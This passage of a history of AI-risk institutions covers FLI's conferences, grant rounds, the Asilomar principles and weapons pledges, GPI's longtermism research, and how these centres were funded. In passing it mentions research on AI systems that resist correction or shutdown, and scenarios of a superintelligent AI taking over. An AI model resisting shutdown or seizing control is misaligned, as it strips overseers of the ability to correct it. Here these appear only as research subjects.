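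LCFI's ten years of Leverhulme money were due to end at about the same time. By then Rachel Adams had become executive director, and Cave was academic director. The staff included several assistant and associate professors, who teach as well as do research, and at least one researcher on a fellowship from UKRI, the British government's research funder. This mix of staff suggests that LCFI now relies less on one large grant and more on degree courses and a mixture of smaller sources, although it still carries the Leverhulme name. CSER is attempting the same change with a single new degree.

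## The Future of Life Institute's conferences and research grants, 2014 to 2020

The five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) all had other occupations when they started it in 2014. Max Tegmark, who became its president, taught physics at MIT, and Anthony Aguirre taught physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Meia Chita-Tegmark was a researcher in developmental psychology at Boston University, and Victoria Krakovna was working on a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. Jaan Tallinn had already co-founded CSER at Cambridge. They held an opening event at MIT that May. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek among the speakers.

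FLI probably didn't set up a research group because it still relied entirely on volunteers in mid-2015. A few people with full-time jobs can organize a conference or run a grant competition, but they can't staff a laboratory. It may also have mattered that Oxford and Cambridge already had existential-risk centers, while few mainstream computer scientists were working on the dangers of AI. FLI said its mission was to "catalyze and support" research, and its first large project was to get those scientists involved.

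### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with 79 participants. FLI's guest list, *The Future of AI*, includes Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Other attendees included economists, legal scholars, several Google employees, Howie Lempel from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Elon Musk.

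FLI kept the meeting private until it was over. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, participants followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. A researcher from a large company could therefore admit to worries about AI without being publicly named. The program covered both long-term and near-term concerns. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that Bostrom spoke on safety research for superintelligence and that Michael Osborne presented his work with Carl Frey on how automation would affect employment.

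Shortly afterward, FLI published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a longer document on research priorities attached. In its call for grant proposals, FLI said that AI researchers had so far worked on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". A route planner, for example, finds the shortest path equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. FLI wanted researchers to study how to make systems do what people want, including future systems that might surpass humans at most mental tasks.

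The letter was easy to sign because it asked for research and proposed no restrictions. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still want self-driving cars to be reliable. In *2015* (2015), a review of FLI's year, the institute's Ariel Conn reported that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end. The participants had all chosen to attend a meeting on the subject, so their signatures are only limited evidence that it changed minds. By the end of the year, 8,600 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

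Within two weeks, on 15 January, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a worldwide research program, most of it for technical work. He was probably concerned about AI before the conference, since he was already an adviser to CSER and had praised *Superintelligence* the year before. The conference gave him a list of respected scientists who shared his concern. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them.

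### The 2015 grant competition

FLI then invited proposals for $6 million of the money. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. Expert reviewers chose roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by mid-May, and a panel made the final decisions in late June. On 1 July, FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

Musk's terms required FLI to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years, which made the money awkward to spend. If the panel had given $500,000 of the first year's money to one-year projects, the same amount would have had no recipient in each of the following two years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how its staff helped applicants spread their budgets over longer periods. Open Philanthropy also added $1,186,000, which covered shorter projects and all the remaining proposals that the panel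 thought strongest.

FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 recipients. Its archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million for the same recipients, perhaps because FLI did not pay out everything it had planned. The smallest grant was $20,000, and the largest by far was $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy, about a fifth of the total. Most grants were small. Many three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

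The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* contains summaries of the projects, which covered very different subjects:

- Dietterich wanted AI systems to notice when they faced a situation their designers had not anticipated, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help.
- Owain Evans worked on inferring what people want from what they do. Existing methods assumed that people choose perfectly, so a program watching someone procrastinate would conclude that they didn't care about their work.
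- Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied simplified models of machines that do not resist correction.
- Heather Roff asked what "meaningful human control" of AI-driven weapons would require, and Peter Asaro asked who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law.
- Seth Baum applied the fault trees that GCRI had used for nuclear war to the ways people might build superintelligence.

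Open Philanthropy praised the panel's choices but found faults in the process. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn before the final round, and Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure to keep budgets low was one reason. That pressure may also help explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the technique behind the field's most rapid progress. Open Philanthropy also thought that FLI had overestimated the number of very good first-round proposals while asking it for money.

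The field was so small that conflicts of interest were hard to avoid. Dewey, who did much of the work of running the competition, was a research fellow at FHI, and the largest grant went to FHI's director. Five applicants were or had been associated with FHI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that several of its employees had friends or former colleagues among the applicants. The panel included people outside this network, and these ties aren't evidence that it chose badly, but much of the praise for the round came from people close to it.

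### What the grantees produced

*AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) records a grant of $255,160 to Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, for predicting when machine-learning systems will fail. Most such systems are designed on the assumption that new data will resemble their training data, and a self-driving system may fail when it does not.

Smaller grants could keep a project running. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a small grant from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace later led the 2017 survey in which AI researchers gave very different answers to two nearly identical questions.

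Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed to study systems that would act as a human operator would have wanted if involved in every decision. He later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Leike, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), also worked on. Stuart Russell's project was on learning human preferences from behavior. He then founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which kept this subject on its agenda and received its own grant from Open Philanthropy. Evans, of FHI, presented a paper at FLI's next conference on the topic of his proposal, learning from "ignorant and inconsistent" people.

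*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a well-known paper from these years, shows how difficult it is to assign credit. It set out five practical research problems about accidents, such as how to stop a robot from damaging other things while it does its job. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received FLI grants, though the $88,050 grant listed under Steinhardt's name was for a summer program. A third, Dario Amodei, had sat on the review panel. Three authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI, so those employers also contributed staff time. FLI had helped bring some of the group together, but they might well have written the paper without it.

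Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to assess what the funding had changed. By then FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. Dewey, who had since moved to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He and his colleagues judged nine more promising and unlikely to have happened without the funding. Eight grants had gone to people and groups in effective altruism who would quite possibly have done similar work anyway, and some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too.

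A count of papers doesn't show how much research the grants made possible, because it includes papers that grantees would have written anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics were describing their existing work as safety research to win money. Its judgments are limited because it had paid for part of the grant round, one of the two main assessors had helped run the round, and it had not studied the projects in depth.

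The competition may have had its largest effect on researchers who didn't receive grants. Nearly 300 applicants had to think about what they could contribute to AI safety, and a prominent grant made the subject more respectable. Russell also persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought this was connected to FLI's letter but couldn't tell whether the grants had contributed.

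### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI brought researchers together again, at Asilomar in California. Speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Bostrom. Before the conference, FLI's staff read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage them, and condensed it into draft principles, as the institute explains in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). At the conference, small groups worked on the wording before everyone debated it. A principle needed the agreement of 90% of participants, according to You On AI's online guide *Asilomar AI Principles*.

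Twenty-three principles passed, covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The last is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity rather than one state or organization.

The 90 percent approval threshold gave the Asilomar principles authority but also made them vague. In a group of 100, eleven objections would be enough to remove a principle, so precise rules that would cost some participants money had little chance of passing. The principles appeal to widely shared ideals, which almost anyone can support as long as nobody has to decide whose ideals those are. By 2018 the endorsers included research leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook and Apple, but endorsement committed their companies to very little because the principles require no reports, set no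 deadlines and carry no penalties.

California's legislature endorsed the principles unanimously in August 2018, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had worked on the text with Assemblyman Kevin Kiley. The endorsement was a concurrent resolution, which expresses the legislature's opinion and doesn't oblige AI companies to do anything, although FLI's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) calls it a "new law".

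For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the signatories have kept to the principles. FLI seems to think they have not avoided a race. Its overview page, *Our work*, introduces a study by Aguirre about "the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create". A company could answer that it competes on speed without neglecting safety, and nothing in the 2017 text would settle the argument. FLI now publishes an AI Safety Index, and seven experts assessed nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. The index is a more useful check than the principles allow, but it assesses the companies' safety practices in general and wasn't designed to test what individual signatories promised in 2017.

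### Letters and pledges on autonomous weapons

FLI also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In July 2015 Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh presented an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people signed it. The signatories included Hassabis, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and six past presidents of AAAI. A separate letter on AI and the economy, which Erik Brynjolfsson led that year after the Puerto Rico conference, collected 1,050 signatures.

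The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the weapons letter with contributing to a United Nations decision to set up a group of governmental experts. This is plausible, but other organizations were campaigning for the same thing, so FLI's share is unknown. The talks produced no ban. In early 2019 Tegmark wrote that the UN effort to limit these weapons had "collapsed" the year before.

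In July 2018 FLI announced a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. By the end of the year 244 organizations and 3,187 people had signed, including Google DeepMind. It is easier to check whether a company builds such weapons than whether it follows most of the Asilomar principles, although secrecy and disputes about what counts as autonomous make breaches harder to prove.

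The clearest success was a threatened boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), which planned an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. Walsh organized the boycott with FLI's help, and more than 50 researchers from 30 countries joined. In less than a week, KAIST promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST depended on foreign academics for its standing, unlike a government or a large arms manufacturer.

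### From general AI to fellowships and faith groups

In 2018, FLI held a second research grant competition, this time on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Krakovna described it as "more narrowly focused" on AGI safety and strategy than the first (Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Nearly 300 | 181 teams |
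| Amount requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Amount awarded | About $7 million | $2 million |
| Number of grants | 37 | 10 |
| Smallest and largest grant | $20,000 and $1.5 million | $78,289 and $276,000 |
| Subject | AI in general, including jobs, law and weapons | AGI safety and strategy |

The largest 2018 grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. The Anh Han, at Teesside University, received $224,747 to model what would make teams in an AI race keep to a safety agreement. Evans and the Stanford computer scientist Stefano Ermon won grants in both rounds. Evans's 2018 grant was $225,000 for work on "factored cognition", dividing a hard question into small parts that separate people or programs can answer. The hope is that people can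 check each part even if nobody could check the whole.

All $2 million came from Musk's original gift. FLI spent $3 million in 2018, mostly on this research, and nothing on fundraising. Its nuclear projects were small by comparison and included a $50,000 award honoring Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disregarded a false warning of American missiles in 1983. His daughter accepted the award after his death. In January 2019 FLI held another conference in Puerto Rico, with AGI as its subject.

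A gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, then allowed FLI to fund research on a larger scale. According to the archived Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute*, FLI announced a $25 million grants program in July 2021. Part of it pays for doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in AI existential safety, so FLI now supports individual researchers early in their careers as well as projects by established academics.

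Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* lists the terms of the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship for students starting that year. The fellowship lasts five years. At American, British and Canadian universities, it covers tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 a year for travel, computing and other research costs. The stipend and expenses could total $250,000 per student, about as much as Liang's whole 2015 grant. The five-year term also avoids a problem with the first round, when FLI had to issue multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it hard for grantees to plan and hire. In 2024 FLI added a doctoral fellowship in US-China AI governance.

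The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* highlights other recent awards for investigative journalism on technology companies and governments, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a project on AI and family life, films and digital content by the company HITRECORD, and a fellowship that prepares people for policy careers in Europe. The institute gave general support to CARMA and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which both do research alongside advocacy or policy work.

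A call with a February 2026 deadline offered religious projects between $30,000 and $300,000 each, for up to three years. Most of the 2015 grants were in a similar range, but the conditions were different. *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*, a summary on an effective altruism website, lists public campaigns, community organizing and policy work as eligible activities, as well as research. Applicants must name moral "red lines" for AI and show that their project could have an impact within a year. Hutter's study of machines that did not yet exist would have had difficulty meeting the one-year condition.

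## The Global Priorities Institute and academic research on longtermism, 2018 to 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its director. GPI wanted philosophers and economists, and later psychologists, to study how to do the most good. It understood "good" impartially, counting a benefit the same whoever receives it. GPI tried to reach these researchers mainly through the journals they already read, whereas the Future of Life Institute had used conferences and grants to interest computer scientists in the dangers of AI.

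### Papers, workshops and students

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) prioritized projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. Such work can take a long time to publish. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2019) was published in a book six years after its first version. In the meantime, other researchers could read it in GPI's working paper series, which was also open to authors from outside the institute.

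The Global Priorities Institute held 20 academic workshops, according to its *History of GPI*. It also held memorial lectures named after Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson, and ran a summer fellowship for people early in their careers. Its predoctoral program gave young economists research experience. The history lists 14 later placements, at universities including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics, but doesn't show how many of the 14 kept working on GPI's questions.

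Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded Greaves as director. She had once combined studies of bednets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to identify the best aid programs, and found that the results varied a lot. As Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, it should be even harder to know what to do in areas with less evidence. She wanted GPI's economists, who had mostly done theory, to do more empirical work, and she wanted the institute to expand into psychology and AI. The psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues later studied how people judge human extinction, and whether warning of disasters damages a person's reputation.

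### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which starts about a century from now. In the 2021 version of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill apply this view to the most important decisions people now face, such as how to spend money for the general good or which career to choose. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

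Their argument has five main premises:

1. The best proven ways of helping people soon save about one life for $4,000. This is GiveWell's estimate for bednets that protect against malaria, and it comes to 0.025 lives per $100.
2. The expected number of future people is enormous. Ten billion lives per century for a million years would be 10^14 lives. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would make the expected number a hundred times larger. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious computers, is 10^24.
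3. Some effects last. Most effects of an action fade or become unpredictable, but extinction is permanent, and a humanity that avoids it may survive for a very long time. A world under the permanent control of a superintelligent machine would also be hard to change.
4. People can influence which of these lasting outcomes occurs. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. This lowers the risk by one in 100,000.
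5. A life counts the same whenever it occurs, and a small chance of a large benefit is worth its probability multiplied by its size.

They then calculate how many lives $100 would save in expectation, using their main estimate of the future population and two much lower ones:

| Spending | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
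| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

If humanity stays on Earth for a million years and never creates conscious machines, AI safety is the only one of the three programs that does more good per dollar than bednets. It also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety spending achieves.

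The argument doesn't require every part of utilitarianism. Some philosophers think that failing to create happy people harms nobody, so they may not regard extinction as astronomically bad. They can still care about preventing an AI takeover if the future population would be large either way and the takeover would determine how well those people live. Greaves and MacAskill do need to assume that future lives count as much as present ones. If there are 100 million lives a year on Earth and each year's lives count 1% less than the previous year's, the whole future counts as about 10 billion lives, and $100 spent on AI saves 0.01 of a life, less than the same amount spent on bednets. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting because they see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less because it happens later.

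Greaves and MacAskill also argue that people have a duty to act on this view. They say one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and nobody's rights are at risk. Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to a vast number of people never add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that voting and cutting carbon emissions also bring only tiny benefits to each person, yet can be obligatory. They concede that these examples may differ in an important way, since neither involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

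These arguments concern how to spend additional money in a world that spends very little on such risks. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted a tenth of its income to the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney examine the gap between what the standard arguments establish and the more sweeping view that people often associate with them.

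### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

People who worked at GPI wrote four of the five works that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists as key objections to longtermism. GPI received money from Open Philanthropy, including two grants totaling £2,395,000 for operating costs, so Cremer and Kemp's concern about researchers censoring themselves applied there too. The funding evidently didn't prevent serious criticism. But these critics shared many of their opponents' assumptions, so their papers are weaker evidence of how GPI would have received a more hostile attack.

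Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, accepts expected value and the importance of future lives, and starts from a model by Toby Ord. Suppose that every century of human life has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The chance of completing one century is 1 - r, the chance of completing two is (1 - r)^2, and so on. The future is therefore worth

v(1 - r) + v(1 - r)^2 + v(1 - r)^3 + ... = v(1 - r)/r

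This is four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a program cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 - f)r, and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 - r)/r for all later ones, or v/r in total. The program is therefore worth

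fr × v/r = fv

The program's value does not depend on the risk r, because a higher risk gives the program more to prevent but shortens the future it saves by the same factor. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely (f = 1) is worth only one extra century, whether r is 20% or 0.1%.

If a program instead removes a fixed amount of risk d, its value is dv/r, so it is worth less when the total risk r is higher. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 10^-12. With ten billion lives per century, this saves 10 lives if the total risk is 0.1% per century, but only 0.05 if it is 20%. In the second case, AI safety still saves twice as many lives as bednets, but the estimate of what the money achieves could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

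Thorstad tries several changes to the model. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century is worth half of the present century's value. If value doesn't grow but the program cuts the risk by a tenth in this and every future century, the benefit is five-ninths of the present century's value, so neither change makes the benefit astronomical.

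Longtermists who think the risk is high usually reject the assumption that it will stay high. Like Ord in *The Precipice*, they expect it to fall steeply later, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. This table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
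|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to end soon and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. One is the hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting everyone would give their governments at most twenty times as many people to protect, which limits how much more reason they would have to act. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth could probably reach Mars.

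Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage the other risks. He says the question is too large for the paper. The omission matters because many of the people he is answering consider AI the largest risk, and they may think that humanity will be much safer if it survives the arrival of superintelligence.

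A longtermist also doesn't have to be confident in the hypothesis. A 1% chance that the most favorable entry in the table is right contributes 0.01 × 160v = 1.6v to the expected value, which is sixteen times the value under constant risk. Thorstad's result is therefore strongest against people who are sure that risk will remain high.

### Will richer societies become safer?

Economists have offered another reason for the risk to fall. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner published a model of economic growth, building on work by Charles Jones, an economist affiliated with GPI. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, another affiliate, released a working paper on the subject through GPI in 2024. As Thorstad describes the 2020 model, a society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods C and producing safety H. The risk at any time is

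risk = δ × C^ε × H^(-β)

Here δ sets the overall level of risk, ε determines how quickly consumption raises it, and β determines how quickly safety lowers it. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption while quadrupling safety halves the risk.

As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose if civilization ends. A society that allocates its resources well will therefore move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proved that under certain conditions this drives existential risk toward zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years, though the risk may rise for several centuries first. Some economists expect pollution to follow a similar pattern, increasing as a country industrializes and decreasing once its people can afford a cleaner environment.

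Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main objections. First, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas engineered pathogens and AI become more dangerous through advances in technology. Safety research can create risks too, since someone could use a system for deflecting asteroids to direct one at Earth. Second, the model gives a reason to think that a well-run world would become safe, but actual governments may not allocate resources well, because each country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

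GPI's economists and affiliates disagreed about how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argued in a book chapter that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective under standard population models. Jones published an article in 2024 on how to weigh the growth AI might bring against the existential risk it might pose.

### How long would the benefit last?

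A donor also has to ask whether later events would undo the good a program does. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which provides about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing catastrophes, for example through research on new pathogens.

To estimate the effect of the research, Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chance of surviving would rise by one percentage point. The $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the world's total over that time. If every hour has the same effect, the donation raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^-14. He thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

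The benefit ends when a later event makes the donation irrelevant. A war in the year 10,000 might destroy the civilization that the research had saved. Or, if humanity died out without the research, another intelligent species might evolve, so a civilization would exist from then on either way. If such events occur at a steady average rate, the expected benefit shrinks over time, as it would under a discount rate.

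Suppose first that ten billion people stay on Earth. The research then adds 2 × 10^-14 × 10^10 = 0.0002 years of healthy life for each year its effect lasts. The effect would have to last 50 million years on average to match the public health program.

If people settle other star systems instead, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, because they spread in every direction. Tarsney assumes that they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that an average star supports 300 million people. Under these assumptions, the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) finds the two options about equally good at a rate of 0.000135 events per year, or roughly a 1.3% chance of an event per century. Below that rate, the research is better. The result depends on how dangerous life will be after the year 3000, which nobody can predict with confidence.

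A longtermist might respond by averaging over the possible rates. In the space settlement model, a rate ten times lower makes the research about ten thousand times more valuable, because the benefit lasts longer and reaches many more stars. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the lower rate is then enough to make the research ten times better than public health. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if people simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the future its success depends entirely on minuscule chances of enormous benefits.

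His calculation also assumes that people can give each possibility a single probability. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at GPI, examined the problem without this assumption. If the evidence supports a range of probabilities, and one option is better than another only when it is better at every probability in that range, then in many choices neither option is better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable range includes probabilities low enough to make AI safety worse than bednets, although they are less sure of this than of their main argument.

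### Tiny chances of enormous value

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always lets a large enough prize outweigh a sure benefit, however small the chance of winning. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

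Nick Beckstead and GPI's Teruji Thomas showed that the obvious solution, ignoring very small probabilities, has a drawback. Someone could trade a certain benefit for a 99% chance of a prize ten times as valuable, then keep trading on the same terms, each time accepting 99% of the previous chance for ten times the prize. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of winning is one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the certain benefit to the final gamble must either refuse one of these trades or have inconsistent preferences. Beckstead and Thomas found that refusing leads to extreme caution in other cases, where even an unlimited increase in the prize can't make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it. Hayden Wilkinson, also at GPI, went further and defended fanaticism in the journal *Ethics*.

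Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the worry about fanaticism may not apply to governments. People wear seat belts for a 500-mile drive, during which the chance of dying is about one in a million. In their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI has a higher chance of preventing a catastrophe, at least one in 100,000. At that rate, a person who gave $10,000 would have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may be too small for someone worried about fanaticism. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

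The comparison with seat belts addresses only the chance that the spending prevents a catastrophe, not the chance that the future contains 10^24 people. Most of those people come from scenarios in which humanity settles space or creates conscious machines. A government that ignored those scenarios would have to use the lowest population estimate, under which AI is the only program in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison that beats bednets.

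### The closure in July 2025

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years. GPI gave the date in its history but did not say why it was closing or where its staff were going. 404 Media reported in *Institute That Pioneered AI 'Existential Risk' Research Shuts Down* that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen fundraising and hiring at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, but this is not evidence of why GPI closed.

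The institute left its research agendas online and invited readers to sign up for news of any future effort to continue its mission. It expected "a community of interested researchers" to pursue many of its topics. By the end, the institute was doing a good deal of work on AI. Elliott Thornley was studying how to design AI agents that don't resist being shut down, and Patrick Butlin had co-written principles for research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Several other papers were still awaiting journal publication.

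*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and Thorstad, also appeared in 2025 from Oxford University Press. The book contains the final version of Greaves and MacAskill's argument.

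## Who paid for the centers, 2005 to 2026

A few wealthy people and foundations paid for most of the centers' work. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from an information-technology entrepreneur and later added European research grants and a contract with an insurer. From 2015 the largest gifts came from people who had made fortunes in software and cryptocurrency, some of whom also invested in AI companies.

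### FHI before and after Open Philanthropy

FHI received £1.3 million from James Martin's gift to Oxford between 2006 and 2012, less than £200,000 a year. The Oxford Martin School, which distributed his money, added £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study the effects of future technologies. The reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and private individuals gave about £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors.

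These shares seem to leave out competitive research grants. They add up to 100% without the European Union's money for the ENHANCE project or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition. FHI also won €2 million from the European Research Council to look for a better guide than the precautionary principle for decisions under extreme uncertainty.

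The academic grants came with the most conditions. In an online comment that Sandberg quotes, FHI explained that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", which forced staff to do some work less relevant to the problems they cared about. The comment also asked private donors not to hold this work against FHI, so it was partly an appeal for money. But Sandberg gives a similar account of ENHANCE, saying that staff produced the results they had promised the EU and tried to protect some time for their own questions. The need to publish work that other academics would recognize also limited whom FHI could hire, as did the outside faculty members on its appointment panels.

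Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than three times the roughly £4.2 million that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given over eleven years. It was unrestricted, but Oxford's limits on hiring left much of it unspent. FHI used its new income to let staff start their own groups. It set up a biosafety team and a two-year program for young researchers, and paid for doctoral scholarships in fields from law to zoology. AI governance became the largest team, but unrestricted money also made FHI broader than when it depended on project grants.

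### Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

After Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in 2015, it operated on much smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Future of Life Institute*, shows yearly general-support grants of $100,000 to $250,000 from 2017 to 2020. FLI's finances changed in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin gave it a very large amount of Shiba Inu (SHIB), a joke cryptocurrency.

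The tokens' creators had sent them to Buterin as a marketing tactic, according to *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026), a news report that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, values Buterin's gift at $665.8 million in its entry *Future of Life Institute*.

A figure like this normally comes from multiplying the number of tokens by the market price on the day. A seller with a large share of the tokens can't get that price for all of them, because each sale pushes the price down. Buterin expected the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to be able to sell only a small portion. FLI reportedly converted about $500 million worth, or three-quarters of the nominal value (MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026)). On its *Finances* page, FLI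 calls the gift "major" and unconditional and says part of it serves as an endowment, but gives no amount.

Most of the money soon left the Future of Life Institute's books. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record total assets of only $11.8 million at the end of 2022 and $1.8 million a year later. The table combines these statements with InfluenceWatch's figure for 2023 income, the 2024 tax filing as summarized in ProPublica's *Future of Life Institute*, and the audited accounts for 2025.

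| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | — | — | $11.8 million |
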